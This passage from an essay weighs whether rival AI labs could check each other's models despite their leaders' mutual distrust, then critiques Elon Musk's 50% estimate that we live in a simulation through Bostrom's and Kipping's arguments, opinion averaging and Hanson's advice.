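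Anthropic, by contrast, is a SpaceX customer. *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filings with the US securities regulator show agreements to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity. That is twice what SpaceX paid for Cursor. The article's title is the kind of thing Musk used to say about Claude. *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that by July he was calling Anthropic the front-runner and admitting that he had been "clearly wrong".

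Musk may have meant his podcast praise of Anthropic's staff, and the company's models had given him good reason to think better of it. But Anthropic is also a large customer of his, which gives him an obvious motive to approve of it. His "evil detector", which none of the staff had set off, also has a poor record by his own account. He helped launch OpenAI with Altman and gave it money for years before deciding that Altman had cheated him.

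Musk has also been accused of deception, and the accusations against him have gone further in court than those against Altman. A jury found that he defrauded Twitter's shareholders in 2022 by threatening to walk away from his purchase of the company. When he asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict, the judge called it "readily apparent" that he was liable for two false statements (Law360, *Musk Fights Uphill To Toss Fraud Verdict Of Twitter Buyout*). In November he asked an appeals court to reverse the verdict, arguing that the shareholders had not shown that his announcement caused the fall in Twitter's share price (The News International, *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court*, 2026).

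Musk's charge against Altman could still be true, but for these reasons his word adds little to the evidence from Sutskever and Toner, and OpenAI has at least as much reason to be wary of him as he has of OpenAI.

### How much trust the checks would need

If Altman is as deceptive as Musk says, that is a reason for competitors to test OpenAI's models during a week of early access rather than rely on OpenAI's own reports. The tests require little trust when the developer can reproduce the results a competitor reports.

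Labs have already cooperated without much goodwill between their leaders. Ough recalls that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast. The two companies still tested each other's models in 2025. Musk also sold computing capacity to a company whose chatbot he had publicly attacked, and a contract presumably protects him better than his impression of its staff does.

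The chief executives needn't be on the weekly calls either. In September Musk said that when many people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their own models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). So he already trusts OpenAI's employees on the subject the calls would cover. The heads of the safety teams could run the calls on a fixed day, with a written agenda.

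Trust matters more when one lab tells another something that the other can't check. Written rules could cover much of this.

| What one lab tells another | Rule that could replace trust | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model you tested is the one we will release | A neutral body keeps a digital fingerprint of the tested model, which changes if anyone alters the weights, and compares it with the released version | The developer changes the filters or instructions around the model |
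| We have repaired the fault | The tester repeats the attack, with variations, before release | The repair blocks only the variations tried |
| We have not kept your model's answers | Testing takes place on a neutral host's computers, and the contract sets a penalty for copying | Testers remember what they learned |
| We know of no other serious danger | A named executive signs the statement and is liable if it is false, and an evaluator inside the lab checks it against internal records | The lab withholds some of the records |

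The accusations against Altman are most relevant to the last row. Toner says Altman gave the board wrong information about safety processes, and a board has far more power to demand documents than a competitor. A signed statement would help, because people are more careful about what they sign when they could lose money or their job for lying. An evaluator with access to staff and records would help more, since Murati discovered the discrepancy over GPT-4 Turbo by asking the lawyer.

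Rules can't make a company join, so Musk and Altman would at least have to approve the agreement. Under a voluntary plan, either man could also withdraw after the first harsh report. Getting their approval may be easier than it sounds on the podcast, because both of their companies had already signed the White House accord, though both men would find it harder to sign an agreement with penalties.

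## Musk's 50% estimate that we live in a simulation

Musk got his 50% by averaging the answers of two dinner guests. The astronomer David Kipping gets almost the same number more carefully in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument* (2020), but only because he starts by giving equal chances to a world with simulated people and a world without them. Nobody has the evidence to measure those chances instead of assuming them. Musk also claimed that our existence shows our simulation is interesting, but that doesn't follow even if we live in one.

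### How Musk reached the figure

In TMTPost's version of the podcast interview, Musk said he had a leading physicist and a leading computer scientist over for dinner and asked them how likely it was that we live in a simulation. The physicist said 0% and the computer scientist said 100%, so Musk thought he should perhaps go with 50%. He added that someone in his position sometimes doubts that what is happening to him is real. Neither TMTPost nor Rockweew names the guests or gives their reasons.

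Musk used to be much more confident that we live in a simulation. Kipping recalls him saying in 2016 that there was a "billion to one chance" that we live in base reality, a world that nobody is simulating. Two years later he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "we are most likely in a simulation, because we exist" (Wall, 2018, *We're Probably Living in a Simulation, Elon Musk Says*). In late 2025 he still called the probability "pretty high", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk on Kamath’s WTF Podcast*.

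Moving from billion-to-one odds that we live in a simulation to even odds requires evidence that is a billion times more likely in base reality than in a simulation. The only evidence Musk mentioned was a physicist's opinion over dinner, which is far weaker than that. He probably didn't think carefully about either number.

Musk usually argues from video games. The News International's *Elon Musk’s cryptic matrix post has people questioning reality* (2026) quotes him saying that games went from very simple to photorealistic within 50 years, and that if the trend continues they will be indistinguishable from reality. He told Rogan that either this will happen or civilisation will end. He leaves out a third possibility, that a civilisation could build such worlds but choose not to. His argument also requires characters who have experiences, and a game can look perfectly real to its player without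 having any such characters.

### Two ways to average opinions

Musk used the plain average of the probabilities. The main alternative is to average the log-odds, which are the logarithms of the odds p/(1 − p), where p is each person's probability for the claim. With two people, the combined odds are then the square root of the product of their odds.

Suppose the physicist had said 0.0001% and the computer scientist 99%. The plain average is about 49.5%. The odds are about one to a million and 99 to one, and

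√(0.000001 × 99) ≈ 0.00995

which is a probability of about 1%. If the physicist then changed the answer from one in a million to one in a billion, the plain average would still be 49.5%, but the log-odds average would drop to about 0.03%.

The plain average makes sense if the guests rely on rival theories, exactly one of which is right, and each theory is equally likely to be the right one. An answer of one in a million affects this average in practically the same way as one in a billion. Averaging the log-odds makes more sense if both guests have thought hard about very small chances and the difference between those numbers is meaningful. It also handles new evidence better, because if both guests learn a fact that doubles their odds, the combined odds double too, which isn't generally true of the plain average. However, one overconfident guest can shift the log-odds average by almost any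 amount.

The second method gives no answer when the estimates are exactly 0% and 100%, because it has to multiply zero by infinity. Such estimates are also strange, since someone who is completely certain could never change their mind, whatever the evidence. The physicist probably meant "negligible" and the computer scientist "almost certain", but using the second method requires knowing how close to 0% and 100% they meant.

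The estimate depends as much on who was invited as on the method. If Musk had invited a second physicist who also said 0%, the plain average would have been 33%. Expertise in either profession is also little help in judging whether an advanced civilisation would want to simulate people, which is one of the main uncertainties.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

The argument behind most of these estimates comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was then at Oxford. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), he argued that at least one of three things is true:

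1. Almost no civilisation at our level survives to become "posthuman", meaning that it has most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running simulations of people like its ancestors.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

He assumes that a computer could have conscious experiences if it copied the workings of a human brain in enough detail, for instance down to single synapses (the connections between nerve cells). He estimates that simulating the whole mental history of humankind might take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² a second. Such a computer could therefore run the simulation with less than a millionth of its power for one second, and a posthuman civilisation might build many of them.

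The share of people like us who live in simulations is

f = pqN / (pqN + 1)

Here p is the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, q is the fraction of those interested in running ancestor simulations, and N is the average number of simulations each interested civilisation runs. There are on average pqN simulated histories for every original one. Bostrom assumes that each simulated history contains as many people as the original, so the number of people cancels out.

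If p and q are both 0.01 and N is a million, pqN is 100 and f is 100/101, so about 99% of people live in simulations even though only one civilisation in 10,000 runs any. But nobody knows p or q, and f depends heavily on them.

| p and q (each) | N | pqN | Share of people in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

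Bostrom answers that N could be vastly larger than a million, so p or q would have to be extremely small to keep f low. He finds a tiny q hard to explain. Even if most advanced civilisations disapproved of simulating people, q would be tiny only if nearly all of them had no one with the wish and the means to do it, or had laws that reliably stopped anyone who did.

### From a share of people to a personal probability

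The formula gives the fraction of people who live in simulations. To get from that fraction to one person's chances, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. Under this principle, if you know that a fraction x of people like you live in simulations, and you can't tell from your experience whether you are one of them, you should assign a probability of x to living in one.

He compares it to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30% of the population has that DNA and you haven't taken a test, you should think there is a 30% chance that you have it, even though your life differs from everyone else's. He also points out that if everybody used the principle to bet on whether they were in a simulation, most people would win.

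Bostrom applies this step only to the question of which person you are, once you know how many people of each kind there are. He doesn't use it to choose between theories about how many there are. His argument therefore gives no probability for the third alternative, and his shorter article *The Simulation Argument* states that it does not purport to show that you are in a simulation. At the end of the 2003 paper, he suggests dividing one's belief roughly evenly between the three alternatives, which would put the chance of a simulation at about a third.

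### How Kipping gets nearly 50%

Kipping objects that the billion-to-one claim assumes somebody runs simulations. He merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into a "physical hypothesis", under which nobody ever simulates conscious beings, either because they can't or because they don't want to. Under the rival hypothesis, one base civilisation and its simulated descendants produce N simulated worlds in total.

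Having no evidence either way, he gives each hypothesis a starting probability of one half. He then considers what we can observe. If all we know is that we exist and think, both hypotheses predict this with certainty, so the probabilities stay at one half. Under the physical hypothesis we are certainly in base reality. Under the other, only one world out of N + 1 is real, so the chance of living in a simulation is

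½ × 0 + ½ × N/(N + 1)

The probability that we live in a simulation is 25% with one simulation, 45% with nine, and just under 50% with a million. Kipping therefore treats 50% as the highest defensible estimate.

We also know that we haven't yet created simulated people, but this makes little difference to the chance that we live in a simulation. In one version of Kipping's model, where every world that hosts simulations runs ten of them, that chance is about 47% if the chain of simulations within simulations is long. If we ever did create such simulations, the physical hypothesis would be false, and we would very likely be living in one too.

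Musk's dinner was a crude version of this calculation. The physicist's 0% follows from the physical hypothesis, and the computer scientist's 100% roughly follows from the other if N is large. Musk weighted them equally, as Kipping does. A plain average is the right method for two rival theories, but its accuracy depends on the weights.

Kipping's even weights are the weak point. The same calculation gives just under a 10% chance that we live in a simulation if someone starts with a 10% chance that anybody ever runs such simulations, and just under 90% if they start with 90%. Dividing belief equally between Bostrom's three alternatives gives a third, although the possibilities haven't changed. Bostrom was careful to avoid this broader kind of indifference. Kipping accepts that one could start below one half because the simulation hypothesis is much more complicated.

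Philosophers also disagree about what a person should conclude from existing at all. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour theories in which more people exist, because they give you more chances to be one of them. If every world has the same population, this changes Kipping's even starting odds into a probability of N/(N + 2) that we are simulated, where N is the number of simulations. For a million simulations, that is 99.9998%. Bostrom has argued against the assumption because it would make a theory with a trillion times as many people as its rival almost certain before anyone had tested it. That seems a good reason to reject the near-certainty, though there is no agreed replacement.

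The philosopher David Chalmers puts the chance that we live in a simulation at 25% or more in his 2022 book *Reality+*. Multiplying a 50% chance that conscious simulated people are possible by a 50% chance that they would greatly outnumber everyone else if they were gives 25%. Chalmers looks for reasons such people might be impossible or rare, which he calls sim blockers, and for signs in our own experience that we are not simulated. He also thinks a simulated world would still be real. Its tables and trees would exist, but they would be made of computation at the lowest level.

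The estimates of a third, a quarter and nearly a half are closer than they seem, because all three come from giving roughly even odds to a few questions that nobody can answer. None of them supports the billion-to-one odds that Musk used to quote, but they don't rule out 5% or 90%.

### Objections to the argument

**Computers may not be conscious.** If no program can have experiences, there could be a trillion simulations with nobody in them. Bostrom explicitly assumes that some programs could have experiences. He keeps the assumption as weak as he can, requiring only that a detailed copy of a brain would be conscious, not that every program that behaves like a person would be. Somebody who thinks experience depends on living cells will still reject this assumption. Without it, the argument fails, and none of the three alternatives has to be true in the sense Bostrom means.

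**Bostrom argues that a simulator wouldn't have to simulate the whole universe.** He accepts that simulating ours down to the last particle would be infeasible without radically new physics, but says a simulator would only have to keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd. It could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form and fill in microscopic detail when somebody looked through a microscope. If somebody noticed a mistake, the simulator could edit their memory or go back a few seconds and run the scene again.

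Kipping adds that the physics we know might be part of the simulation, so it may not limit what a computer outside could do. That is a fair answer to people who say physics forbids a simulation, but Bostrom's estimates of what a planet-sized computer could do rest on the same physics. If that physics is no guide to the outside world, his estimates aren't evidence that anyone there has enough computing power.

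**Most simulated people couldn't simulate anyone.** The physicist Sean Carroll pointed out an apparent contradiction in the simulation argument, which starts from the idea that civilisations like ours can simulate conscious people but leads to the conclusion that ours probably can't. Each simulated world has less computing power than the one running it, so the chain of simulations within simulations must stop somewhere. If a tenth of simulated worlds run 1,000 simulations each, about 99% of all worlds are in the last layer, where nobody can simulate conscious people.

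Kipping replies that people in the last layer could still build very detailed simulations that fell just short of consciousness, and would reasonably infer that better ones were possible. This removes the contradiction, since their conclusion would be true of other worlds. But it also makes our own technological progress weaker evidence than Musk suggests in his video-game argument, because the same progress could happen in a world where it stops before simulations become conscious.

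**Counting people may be the wrong method.** *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls it naive to divide the number of simulated people by the total, and offers a different calculation. It points out that any practical simulation has to be an approximation. A person's mind could therefore, in principle, contain enough information to tell whether it was simulated, but the person wouldn't have the computing power to work it out. If that is right, Bostrom's indifference step still holds in practice, because people can't tell whether they are simulated.

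**Mathematics may rule out a simulation.** In 2025 the physicist Mir Faizal and three co-authors, including Lawrence Krauss, claimed to have shown that the universe cannot be a simulation. They rely on Kurt Gödel's theorem that if a set of rules is consistent, can express arithmetic and can be listed by a computer, then some true statements can't be proved from it. They argue that a complete theory of physics would also leave some truths unprovable, so reality must include truths that no algorithm can derive. Since a simulation runs entirely on algorithms, they conclude that our world isn't one.

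But running a process is different from proving everything about it. In the Game of Life, a simple program by the mathematician John Conway, cells on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether a given other pattern will ever appear, yet a laptop can run the game step by step. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that something in nature does what no computer can, and no experiment has found such a thing. Even then, a machine in a world with different physics might be able to do it.

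### Whether boring simulations end early

Musk said that if we live in a simulation, it is an interesting one, because boring ones get "truncated". He concluded that the most important thing is not to be boring.

The people in a boring simulation also exist until somebody switches it off. They could use Musk's argument the day before, and they would be wrong. What he can say is that if boring simulations end sooner, a larger share of those still running will be interesting. How much larger depends on two numbers. If b is the share of new simulations that are boring, and r is how long these run compared with interesting ones, then at any moment the boring share is

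br / (br + 1 − b)

Suppose 90% of simulations are boring and run a tenth as long as the others. If simulators start new ones at a steady rate, ending the boring ones early cuts their share of running simulations from 90% to 0.09/0.19, or about 47%.

| Boring share of new simulations | Running time compared with interesting ones | Boring share of those running |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | one tenth | 47% |
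| 90% | one hundredth | 8% |
| 99% | one tenth | 91% |

The length of our history would be better evidence than our existence that our world is interesting. If simulators always ended boring worlds within 1,000 years, ours would have to be interesting to have lasted the 5,500 years since the first writing. But the simulation might have started last week, with the clay tablets already in the ground and our memories in place. Kipping mentions Bertrand Russell's version of this worry, in which the world is only minutes old.

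Musk also assumes that simulators want entertainment. A historian might simulate a dull century because it happened, and a scientist might need hundreds of uneventful worlds to compare with one in which something changed. Such simulators would have no reason to stop a simulation because it was boring, and might prefer one in which nothing surprising happened.

Musk has held a version of this view for years. Futurism's *The Most Far-Out Statements From Elon Musk’s Wide-Ranging Interview With Joe Rogan* records that in 2018 he compared simulations to action films, which take a year of tedious shooting to produce two or three hours of excitement. He asked why anyone would make a boring simulation. In October 2026 he seemed to think that people do make boring simulations and then stop them. The two views are compatible if simulators can't predict how a world will turn out, but then making a simulation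 is rather unlike editing a film.

Musk used the comparison again in an interview with the magazine *Tablet*, published on 1 December. According to Huxiu, he now thinks the world outside the simulation may be very dull, and that each layer is a highlights version of the one above. But our world contains more sleeping and waiting than one would expect in a highlights version. He could answer that life outside is duller still, but nobody can check that, so no evidence could count against the idea.

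In the same interview, he suggested that dark matter could be a bug. A programmer might have made the stars a simple background, and the simulation's inhabitants then built telescopes good enough to show that the stars moved wrongly. Dark matter is weak evidence for this, because physicists have often found unexplained motions without concluding that the world was simulated. In the 19th century, for example, irregularities in Uranus's orbit led to the discovery of Neptune. The idea also fits poorly with Bostrom's simulators, who could correct an error or edit the memory of anyone who had seen it.

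### Hanson's advice for people in a simulation

In a 2001 essay, *How to Live in a Simulation*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that if you might be living in a simulation, then other things being equal you should care less about others and live more for today. He also advised trying to take part in pivotal events, being entertaining and praiseworthy, and keeping the famous people around you happy and interested in you.

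Musk's advice not to be boring is close to part of this, but Musk talks about a whole world that ends if it gets dull, while Hanson considers simulations that may cover only a few people or a short time, perhaps with the simulators playing the famous roles. Being interesting then matters to you personally, even if your world as a whole is in no danger, because a person far from the action might not exist in any detail. Saving for retirement could also be pointless if the simulation stops first.

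Hanson's reasoning is more careful than Musk's because he doesn't claim to know that we are interesting. He asks what would be worth doing given some chance that we live in a simulation. Whether a behaviour is worthwhile depends on the product of three things: the chance that you are in a simulation, the chance that its makers reward that behaviour, and the size of the reward. That product has to exceed what you would lose by the behaviour if the world is real.

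The advice runs into trouble with the second number. Simulators might reward drama, but they might equally reward kindness, or switch off a dramatic world because it uses too much computing power. Hanson takes some guidance from the stories and games people already enjoy, which is reasonable if our simulators are our descendants. If they aren't, we have no particular reason to expect them to share our taste. Caring less about other people would also certainly do harm if those people are real, and they may well be conscious even if they aren't real.
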